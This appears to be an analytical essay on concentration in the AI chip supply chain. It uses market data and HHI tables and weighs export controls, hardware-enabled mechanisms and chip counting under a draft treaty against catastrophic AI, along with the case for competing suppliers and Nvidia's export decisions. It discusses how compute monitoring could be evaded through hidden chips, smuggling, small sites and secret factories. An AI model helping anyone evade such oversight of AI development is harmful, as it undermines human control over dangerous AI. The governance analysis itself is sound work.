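# Vertical integration in the AI chip industry and the governance of computing power

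## The AI chip stack and the three levers governments use on it

The AI chip stack is the chain of industries that produces the computing power used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. It starts with design software and passes through chip design, fabrication, memory, packaging and server assembly to the data centres that house the servers. Most of these layers belong to different companies in different countries, and in a few of them a single company supplies nearly the whole world.

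Governments care about this chain because hardware is the part of AI they can most easily control. Anyone with access to a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it, while copying a chip takes a factory that costs billions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make computing power governable. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Computing power is also quantifiable, and a few companies dominate several key steps of production.

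Unlike the other properties, the last one can change. A chip is a countable physical object whoever makes it, but firms and governments are spending heavily to change how many companies can make one.

Three levers exploit these properties. Export controls require a government licence to supply certain chips, or access to them, to certain countries or users. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its built-in software that report or limit where and how the chip runs. Compute monitoring tracks who owns, hosts and uses large amounts of AI computing power.

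### From design software to data centre

An AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, can hold tens of billions of transistors. Engineers start by laying them out with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and the German group Siemens lead the EDA market, according to the OECD background note *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025). EDA firms develop their software alongside the factories' design kits so that a finished layout matches what a particular factory can make. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, such as the part that connects a chip to a network port. The British firm Arm is a leading supplier of these blocks.

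Nvidia dominates accelerator design but owns no chip factories. Its graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for video games, suit AI because they perform many calculations at once. Jackson and Hogg put its share of GPUs for AI above 80 per cent. Much of its dominance comes from CUDA, the software environment it built for its hardware, because customers who switch chips may have to switch software too. AMD is its most direct rival, and Intel has only a very small share. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design custom chips, first for their own use, and these do a growing part of the world's AI work.

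Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is by a wide margin the leading foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other designers. In 2024 TSMC's leadership said that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators used the company's technology. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but neither has brought an EUV model to market.

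TSMC's challengers Intel and Samsung both had devices of the newest generation, 2-nanometre, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), which did not expect TSMC's until the third quarter. But TSMC took 72.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter, compared with Samsung's 5.9 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

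An accelerator also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. Only three companies supply it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the rounded figures add to 101). SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American.

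Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working accelerator. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes this design in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* and identifies packaging as the main bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic chips. Accelerator designers therefore compete with phone and laptop makers for logic chip production, but almost entirely with one another for packaging and HBM.

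The shortage has since eased in packaging and tightened in fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. In March 2026, the market-research firm IDC (2026) reported that TSMC had raised it to 125,000. TrendForce found that TSMC's advanced fabrication lines were full by the second quarter of 2026.

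Server makers then mount the accelerators in racks with power, cooling and networking. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, alongside American brands such as Dell and Supermicro. Data centres are the last link in the chain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead cloud hosting, the business of renting out computing power over a network, while smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius specialise in renting out AI computing. Some AI companies run private clusters, and governments own facilities for academic or military use.

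### Measuring concentration within a layer

"Few suppliers" can mean one, three or seven. Economists compare markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each *s* is a firm's share in per cent. The maximum, for a market with one seller, is 100² = 10,000. A firm with 90 per cent contributes 90² = 8,100 points by itself. The remaining tenth of the market then hardly matters: one rival holding all of it would add 100 points, and ten rivals with 1 per cent each would add 10. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. US competition agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023; the previous guidelines, of 2010, drew the line at 2,500.

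Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured most of the stack on this scale, using mainly 2025 market data as of July 2026. The table combines those figures with newer shares for foundries and HBM. Where a source published only shares, the index is the sum of their squares. "At least" marks an index calculated from the leader's share alone.

| Layer or input | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Period | Source |
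|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Accelerator design | 86% (Nvidia) | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Fabrication, leading edge | about 90% (TSMC) | at least 8,100 | at most 1.2 | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Fabrication, all generations | 72.5% (TSMC) | about 5,350 | 1.9 | Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
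| High-bandwidth memory | 50% (SK Hynix) | about 3,900 | 2.6 | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud hosting | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 | 2025 | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu gives no index for server assembly. It is clear enough that the market for the finished service is moderately competitive, while several of the steps needed to produce it each have one dominant supplier. The individual numbers are less reliable than this general pattern, for a few reasons.

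TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. It holds about 90 per cent of advanced fabrication. Among foundries of every generation, it holds 72.5 per cent by TrendForce's count, or 73 per cent according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. IDC uses a broader category that also counts companies making their own non-memory chips, and expects TSMC to have 44 per cent of it in 2026. Squaring 90, 72.5 and 44 gives roughly 8,100, 5,260 and 1,940. The narrow definition is the most relevant for AI accelerators, because older factories cannot make them. The packaging figure has a related weakness. CoWoS is TSMC's own name for its process, so the score depends on whether rival processes at Samsung and Intel count as substitutes.

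Shares also move quickly. A year before the quarter in the table, SK Hynix had 64 per cent of HBM, Samsung 15 and Micron 21, which gives an index of about 4,760. The index fell to 3,900 by the quarter in the table without any new supplier. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein used regional export statistics to estimate that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion.

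Akimitsu labels the cloud index a proxy because it measures revenue from cloud infrastructure of all kinds, whereas a regulator of AI would want to know who holds the accelerators. The older, often-cited figure of 92 per cent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication comes from a 2021 report.

Finally, even where the index is high, a supplier can hurt others only if the layer is a chokepoint, meaning that one party controls nearly all supply and the substitutes are poor. Akimitsu points out that a slight rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 2 per cent of a product's cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price adds about 0.2 per cent, which matters little to buyers, but losing the input altogether stops production. For small but irreplaceable inputs, denial of supply is therefore a much greater danger than a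 price rise, and it gives governments with export controls much more leverage.

### Integration across layers

Concentration describes a single layer, while vertical integration means that one party controls several successive layers. The two often don't occur together. ASML has no rival in EUV machines but makes no chips. Samsung makes memory, runs a foundry and does its own advanced packaging, yet has under 6 per cent of foundry revenue. Google designs accelerators, runs data centres and builds its own AI models, but does not lead the cloud market.

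The most familiar form of integration is ownership. Google's TPU accelerators run in Google's data centres and serve its Gemini models, though TSMC or another foundry still makes the chips. Nvidia started with GPUs and moved into neighbouring markets, including networking equipment through its purchase of Mellanox. Jackson and Hogg observe that the industry's complexity historically kept any one company from producing everything. Even the most integrated firms still buy several layers of the stack from others.

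Companies can also tie layers together with minority stakes and long contracts. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) lists partnerships, long-term commitments and minority shareholdings alongside vertical mergers. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion order with the cloud company CoreWeave, in which it had already invested, and agreed to buy, through to 2032, any capacity CoreWeave could not sell. That month it also announced a $5 billion investment in Intel for roughly 4 per cent of the company. In October AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with GPUs and gave it an option on about a tenth of AMD's shares. Each of these deals gives a supplier and a customer a financial interest in the other's success without giving either full control of the other.

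In a national stack, separate companies hold successive layers inside one country. China has made the clearest attempt to build one. Huawei designs accelerators and had an estimated 28 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025, compared with Nvidia's 54 per cent. SMIC, a Shanghai foundry, had 5.4 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, just behind Samsung. CXMT's share of the market for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM derives, rose from 4 to 10 per cent in a year, but Counterpoint Research lists no Chinese supplier of HBM. Governments elsewhere are also buying stakes in chipmakers. In 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of Intel.

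Concentration can be much higher when measured by country instead of by company. The HBM index is about 3,900 by company, but it rises to about 7,200 when Samsung and SK Hynix are combined as South Korea. Akimitsu finds an even wider gap among developers of frontier AI models, where the index is around 500 by company and over 5,000 by country. A competition authority will usually care about the company figure, but the country figure often matters more for an export control because one government's licensing office can bind every company in its territory.

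### How each lever works

Export controls usually use performance to determine which chips they cover. In the US rule of October 2023, the main measure is "total processing performance", the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores around 15,800, above the threshold of 4,800. A second test uses performance divided by chip area, to catch small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

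An exporter must apply to the US Commerce Department for a licence to sell a chip above the threshold if the rules name the destination or the customer. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Rules on remote access apply the same approach to customers who rent chips over a network.

Most accelerators are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would miss them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over certain foreign-made chips if they were made using US technology or software, or in a factory that relies on US-origin equipment. Nearly every advanced factory uses American equipment and nearly every designer uses American EDA software, so a licensing decision in Washington can bind TSMC. ASML's machines are a partly separate case because the Dutch government issues its own export licences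 for them. Export controls thus apply to the design and sale of accelerators, but their reach abroad comes from design software, factory equipment and fabrication.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms build part of the enforcement into the chip. A chip might periodically check for a digitally signed permit and slow down or stop if the permit has expired. Sastry and colleagues discuss this kind of remote enforcement, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and a scheme in which several parties must consent before a risky training run can go ahead. Location verification is a more modest version that checks roughly where a chip is, usually from the time a signal takes to travel to it and back. All of these depend on the chip's design, which the foundry follows, and on its firmware, the built-in software that the designer usually maintains after the sale. A government therefore needs the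 designer's cooperation or a law that compels it, and chips from designers it cannot persuade or compel will lack these functions.

Compute monitoring relies more on records and checks than on engineering. Sellers can record the serial number and buyer of each accelerator, a registry can track later resales, and inspectors can compare the registry with the chips in the racks. Cloud companies can verify their customers' identity and report unusually large training runs. Sastry and colleagues include an international chip registry and mandatory reporting by cloud providers among their illustrative mechanisms. They also warn that such schemes can leak commercial secrets, threaten personal privacy and concentrate power, and they differ widely among themselves on which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Monitoring applies at the point of sale, in server assembly and above all in hosting.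 Hosting has the lowest index in the table, so monitoring depends on the cooperation of many more companies than the other two levers do.

A change in the structure of the stack could therefore help one lever and weaken another. For example, a new accelerator designer is one more company that must agree to build in a tracking function, but its entry may not change export controls' reliance on a single lithography supplier. Do export controls, hardware-enabled mechanisms and compute monitoring work better when a few integrated firms control the stack, or when many firms share it?

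People who work on the AI chip supply chain hold four main views on its concentration. Some would keep it concentrated, because a government can direct a few companies more easily than many. Others would add competing suppliers, because relying on a few companies makes the chain fragile and gives those companies power over the governments that depend on them. A third group expects export controls to create new competitors, because buyers who lose access to foreign chips have a strong reason to pay for domestic ones. A fourth group thinks only the most concentrated step matters, because a government that controls one irreplaceable step can tolerate any number of competitors at the others.

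## The case for keeping the supply chain narrow

The fullest case for leaving the AI chip supply chain concentrated comes from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned mainly with the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day judged it too dangerous. He calls the concentration of the supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". If a government ever needs to locate every accelerator, it can do so most easily while a handful of factories make nearly all of them.

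The idea predates Barnett's paper. Sastry and colleagues list concentration among four properties that make computing power governable, and they single it out because it strengthens the other three. A seller can exclude a buyer only if the buyer has no other supplier, and officials can count a country's chips more easily when a few companies hold the sales records. They contrast chips with the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. But they were describing the supply chain as it stood in 2024 and warned that its structure could change, whereas Barnett recommends keeping it concentrated.

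### What the count is for

Barnett assumes the regime proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that he co-wrote. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the limit.

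To enforce the agreement, member states would put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspectors. Training on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a cluster below the size limit would be of little use for cheating. States would also track chip production and restrict research that makes training much cheaper.

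The regime targets training because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Existing models could stay in service, assuming they are not catastrophically dangerous. That assumption may not hold for long, because companies are racing to build models that can automate AI research, which Barnett counts as dangerous.

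Barnett says the same infrastructure would help a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI development. It would be much less useful to a government that relied on legal liability after harm occurs.

### Counting chips where they are made

Scher and colleagues observe that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. Inspectors at those plants could record each accelerator as it is made, then follow it through testing, packaging and server assembly to a declared data centre. A chip registry of the kind Sastry and colleagues describe would show who last held any chip that went missing.

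A factory might under-report its output. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests putting instruments on the chipmaking machines, checking purchases of materials and monitoring what leaves the factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) adds that a plant's floor area or number of lithography machines limits how much it can produce. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. For thirteen years, it allowed inspectors to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants.

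Inspectors at the factory can also check what kind of chip is being made. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists compliance with output caps, the use of approved designs and the presence of hardware-enabled mechanisms among the things inspectors could verify.

Barnett considers all this much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. The reason is simple accounting:

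hidden chips next year = hidden chips this year − chips worn out + new chips diverted

Counting chips where they are made pushes the number of new chips that go uncounted towards zero. Accelerators typically last only a few years, so the stock of hidden chips would then shrink by itself. If new chips keep leaking out, inspectors have to keep searching for them indefinitely.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, tested this kind of regime by asking which part fails first as violations require less computing power. They concluded that tracking new chips still works but finding hidden ones fails. Using Epoch AI's data, they put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. They expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million is also traceable, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

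Finding those chips from outside gets harder as sites get smaller. Satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely because of their cooling equipment. One image-recognition program found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, so officials would need sales records, informants and searches to find sites with between 16 and 10,000. The size of the site matters much less for a new chip that has been recorded from the factory onwards.

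This is good support for Barnett's ranking, but it isn't fully independent, because Koopmanschap and Barten took their model of a working regime largely from the MIRI draft. They also assessed technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

Counting chips at declared factories would fail if someone could build a secret one. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to sites that international inspectors were visiting, and the inspectors learned of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. A secret plant for frontier AI chips would be much harder to build. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today because such plants are so large and complex, and they expect that to last for some years. Building a secret plant would become easier if cruder chips could do the same damage.

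### Barnett's proposals and the losses he thinks hard to reverse

Barnett wants governments to keep export controls on chipmaking equipment so that the ability to manufacture chips does not spread to more countries. At a minimum, he would let the equipment go only to places likely to comply with a later verification regime. His other proposals would make a count useful:

- locate existing stockpiles of chips and act against smuggling;
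- require new chips to carry location tracking that the owner cannot switch off;
- steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips;
- pay for research on mechanisms that tell training apart from ordinary use;
- make AI companies report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware;
- begin exchanging information with China.

He presents these as precautions with little downside, not a halt. Nobody knows in advance where the point of no return lies, so he would rather act too early than too late.

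Barnett also rates fifteen ways of losing the option to restrain AI by how hard they would be to undo:

| Barnett's rating | Losses |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Cheaper training through better algorithms; new AI paradigms; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of AI that can run and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; training spread across many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
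| Reversible | Subverted chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing verification; weak enforcement |

He rates a dispersed supply chain as a serious loss but not among the worst. It matters because it makes other losses worse, as cheaper training does more damage when there are more untracked chips.

Better algorithms could also make the chip count obsolete. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 14 in six years, which is under the treaty's limit. At the fastest, it would need about three in two years. Even a perfect record of every new chip would not help then, so the regime has to restrict research as well, which many people will find the hardest part to accept.

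### Factories matter more than designers

The argument that a narrow supply chain makes chips easier to count barely depends on Nvidia's dominance, though advocates often cite it alongside TSMC's. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and AMD's accelerators pass through the same few plants, where inspectors can count them regardless of who designed them. If ten new companies designed accelerators and all used TSMC, the concentration index for chip design would fall, but there would be no more sites to inspect.

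More chip designers would make some extra work for inspectors, who have to tell accelerators from phone processors and would need to recognise each new design. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because accelerators stand out by their large high-bandwidth memory and circuits for multiplying matrices.

Packaging may be an even better stage than fabrication for counting accelerators. The factories that make accelerator chips also make phone and laptop processors, so an inspector there has to tell them apart, while nearly everything on a CoWoS packaging line is an accelerator.

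Market share is also the wrong measure of how easily chip production can be inspected, and a government's leverage doesn't rise in proportion to it. If TSMC opened plants in five more countries, its share would stay the same, but inspectors would have to deal with five more governments.

### An illustration of how inspection grows

Suppose a full yearly count at one chip factory takes 140 inspector-days. That is the top of a range Baker quotes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for large nuclear sites: ten inspectors for fourteen days. Suppose too that every country with a factory needs 200 inspector-days a year for an office and records, and that every pair of countries needs 50 more to reconcile shipments between them. Those last two numbers are invented, and the whole example is illustrative. With F factories in C countries, the yearly effort is:

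140 × F + 200 × C + 50 × C(C − 1)/2

| Factories | Countries | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 620 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,170 |
| 12 | 1 | 1,880 |
| 12 | 6 | 3,630 |

Each extra factory adds a fixed amount of work, but each extra country adds more than the one before because it has to be reconciled with all the others. Spreading the same three factories over three countries nearly doubles the work.

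Yet even the largest total comes to about 18 full-time inspectors, at 200 working days each. The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections in a year and has some 700 facilities under its safeguards, whereas TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern plants. Inspectors' wages are therefore a weak reason to keep the chain narrow. Lost production could be a stronger one. Baker warns that costs could be much higher if counting interrupted the factories.

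The number of governments matters more. If each one has a 95 per cent chance of staying in the arrangement for a decade, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them stay is 95 per cent with one government, 86 per cent with three and 74 per cent with six. The harm from a departure depends on what the departing country can make, but a narrow chain has fewer points of failure.

### Whose cooperation the argument needs

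A narrow supply chain involves few governments, but this is an advantage only if they agree to take part. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which could not easily sign a treaty led by Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. This precedent makes inspection in Taiwan plausible, though it is unclear whether Beijing would accept the same arrangement for an industry it regards as strategic.

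China is the harder case because Huawei's accelerators and SMIC's factories already form the beginnings of a separate chain, and a count in Taiwan would miss whatever it produces. Under the draft treaty, members could sell each other chipmaking equipment only with the consent of an executive council whose founding members are the United States and China. China would therefore be joining a regime in which Washington could veto the tools it needs to catch up. Barnett wants equipment controls now and Chinese cooperation later, but the controls may well make that cooperation harder to get. He says that restraint needs diplomacy, and he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep mistrust. But those inspections covered weapons each side had built itself, while China would also be agreeing to remain dependent on the other side's suppliers.

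Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the two countries would check each other, so their favourable result does not address this problem. The technical half of Barnett's argument holds up well as long as leading-edge production stays where it is, but the political half rests mostly on his hope that leaders would cooperate if they were frightened enough.

Being able to count chips also gives governments power that could be misused. Sastry and colleagues warn that remote shut-off functions and central databases would attract attackers, that companies might exploit the state's control of computing power for their own ends, and that centralised power has often entrenched inequality and suppressed dissent. They recommend leaving consumer hardware alone, reviewing the rules at least once a year and letting people challenge decisions in court. Data-centre AI chips were under 1 per cent of high-end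 chips in 2022, so a rule limited to them could leave nearly all high-end chips untouched.

Scher and colleagues concede that their regime could be abused, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. That reply will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since to everyone else the new powers are a definite drawback and the danger they guard against is speculative. Safeguards on regulators would also do nothing to limit the suppliers' power. Having so few plants makes chips easy to count, but it also lets the plants' owner, or the government with authority over it, cut off everyone else.

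## The case for more competing suppliers

Barnett assumes that a government can direct a dominant supplier, but people who want more competition in AI chips worry that such a large and necessary supplier will end up directing government policy. They usually criticise Nvidia, which sells most of the world's accelerators and applies for the licences to export them.

People with quite different politics support this view. Brands (2026), in *Nvidia's power is distorting America's AI strategy*, welcomes American dominance of chip design but thinks Washington would rely less on Nvidia if two or three US firms were competing for the lead. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Nvidia Is a National Security Risk* (2025) calls the company a formidable obstacle to American dominance in AI. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, comes from the antimonopoly tradition,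 which treats private control of an essential input as both a political and an economic problem. He and Tejas Narechania have proposed governing AI's chip and cloud layers somewhat like railways and utilities, by requiring companies to treat customers equally and limiting their ownership of neighbouring layers.

JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes the broadest version of this case in *The Risks of America's Dependence on Nvidia and How to Address Them*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026. He describes the United States as "deeply dependent on one executive, one company and Taiwan", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Urged to Diversify Chip Production as Nvidia Reliance Raises Risks* (2026).

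### What a dominant seller stands to gain

Export controls require companies to refuse paying customers, so every supplier has some reason to want them loosened, and a dominant supplier has more reason than most. Suppose that relaxing a rule would bring the industry $1 billion in profit. A company with 90 per cent of sales would gain $900 million and could sensibly spend tens of millions campaigning for the change. If ten equal companies shared the market, each would gain $100 million and would prefer to let the others pay for the campaign, which economists call the free-rider problem. Competition would probably also shrink the $1 billion, because the ten companies would undercut one another in the newly opened market.

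Nvidia's accounts don't support the stronger claim, often made by critics, that the company depends on sales the government wants to stop. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, it sold $4.6 billion of the H20, an accelerator it had designed for China, which was about a tenth of its revenue (Nvidia, 2025). In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, twice the figure of a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

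Still, $4.6 billion a quarter would be worth lobbying for, even at only 4 per cent of current revenue. Nvidia's accounts also don't show how much it earns from chips that reach China through intermediaries, because it books those as sales to somebody else. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Nvidia is paid when a server maker buys the chip, so later diversion costs it nothing unless somebody finds out.

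### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the US performance limits. In April 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at President Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. The White House then reportedly paused a plan to restrict the chip, according to Fortune (2025). *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China* (Feng, 2025) reports that the government went ahead with the restriction within days. Nvidia dates the order to 9 April. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it no longer needed.

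The government reversed itself that summer and began issuing H20 licences in July. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay it 15 per cent of the proceeds from approved sales of certain chips to China. Fortune reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said at the end of August that no regulation yet put the payment into law. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objected that the sales either were a security risk or were not. By late October, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025), and 15 per cent of that is about $7.5 million.

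In December 2025 the administration approved a much stronger chip, the H200, for selected Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau turned the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, set out its terms, which also cover comparable chips from other designers:

- officials consider each application on its merits, where they previously started from a presumption of refusal;
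- the applicant certifies that the exports will not materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American users;
- total shipments to China stay at or below half of equivalent shipments to US users;
- the seller identifies downstream users and prevents unauthorised remote access;
- the chips pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

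The detour probably has a legal purpose. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which made the 15 per cent payment vulnerable in court, whereas a tariff applies to imports.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese factories would make that year. They estimate that the H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. In February 2026 Nvidia announced a licence to sell a small number, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026), but it then sold none. By spring, Beijing was blocking sales by refusing to approve purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Beat Expectations Again but the China Question Still Looms*.

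### How much of this was Nvidia's doing?

Huang had access to the president, and the government later adopted policies that he had publicly asked for, but this doesn't show that his access led to those policies. The dinner is especially weak evidence, because the April 2025 export restriction came within days of it and cost Nvidia billions of dollars. That restriction is also hard to reconcile with the view that Nvidia dictates export policy.

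Nvidia says it wants to sell chips to China because US export controls have backfired. In May 2025 its CEO, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure that had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to catch up, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025). He told reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent over four years of tightening controls, according to Quartz. In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, but that the government sets the policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

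The administration gave very similar reasons. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan: "Winning the AI race = market share." David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned that Huawei chips running Chinese models would otherwise win over much of the developing world. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the H20 licences were meant to keep China dependent on American technology. In May 2025 the administration also withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have limited AI chip exports much more widely, a decision Huang praised.

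Critics find the overlap suspicious, but the public evidence can't settle the motive, because officials who sincerely believed in the market-share argument would have made the same decisions. The AI Frontiers article instead disputes the argument itself. It reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 AI models on American hardware in 2024, and concludes that American chips don't commit a customer to American models.

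The payments added a conflict of interest on the government's side. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said they would set a precedent that encouraged officials to grant licences. His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said they showed China that American security principles were negotiable for a fee, as Fortune reported. Trump's disclosed Nvidia shares have raised a similar concern. More competition among chip designers would solve neither problem, since the government would still collect a quarter of every sale, whoever made the chip.

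When Huang resigned in November 2026, Patel and colleagues predicted that Congress would restrict chip sales faster without the industry's "biggest defender". That would have been a useful test of his personal influence, but he returned to the job after eleven days.

### Who knows where the chips go

Export officials often depend on the companies they regulate for facts about products, customers and shipments. This dependence grew in 2025. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that the National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise, that specialists were leaving the Commerce Department, and that tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck.

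The H200 rule relies heavily on the seller's word. Nvidia knows its order book and its claims on TSMC's capacity, and officials would struggle to check a certificate about either without asking Nvidia. Nvidia also has limited knowledge of who uses its chips. It sells mostly to server makers, and when Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that those users were not his customers. Nvidia had learned from press reports about affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of its chips, and was still investigating them, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Fleet Intelligence, a location-checking system that Nvidia developed to detect smuggling, may help, but Huang conceded that some customers and countries would not accept it.

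With competing suppliers, officials could compare the demand each one reports. If AMD and Nvidia reported very different demand from the same country, that would be worth investigating. Each company would also have a reason to report the other's suspicious customers. I think advocates of competition make too little of these advantages.

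## The case that controls create their own rivals

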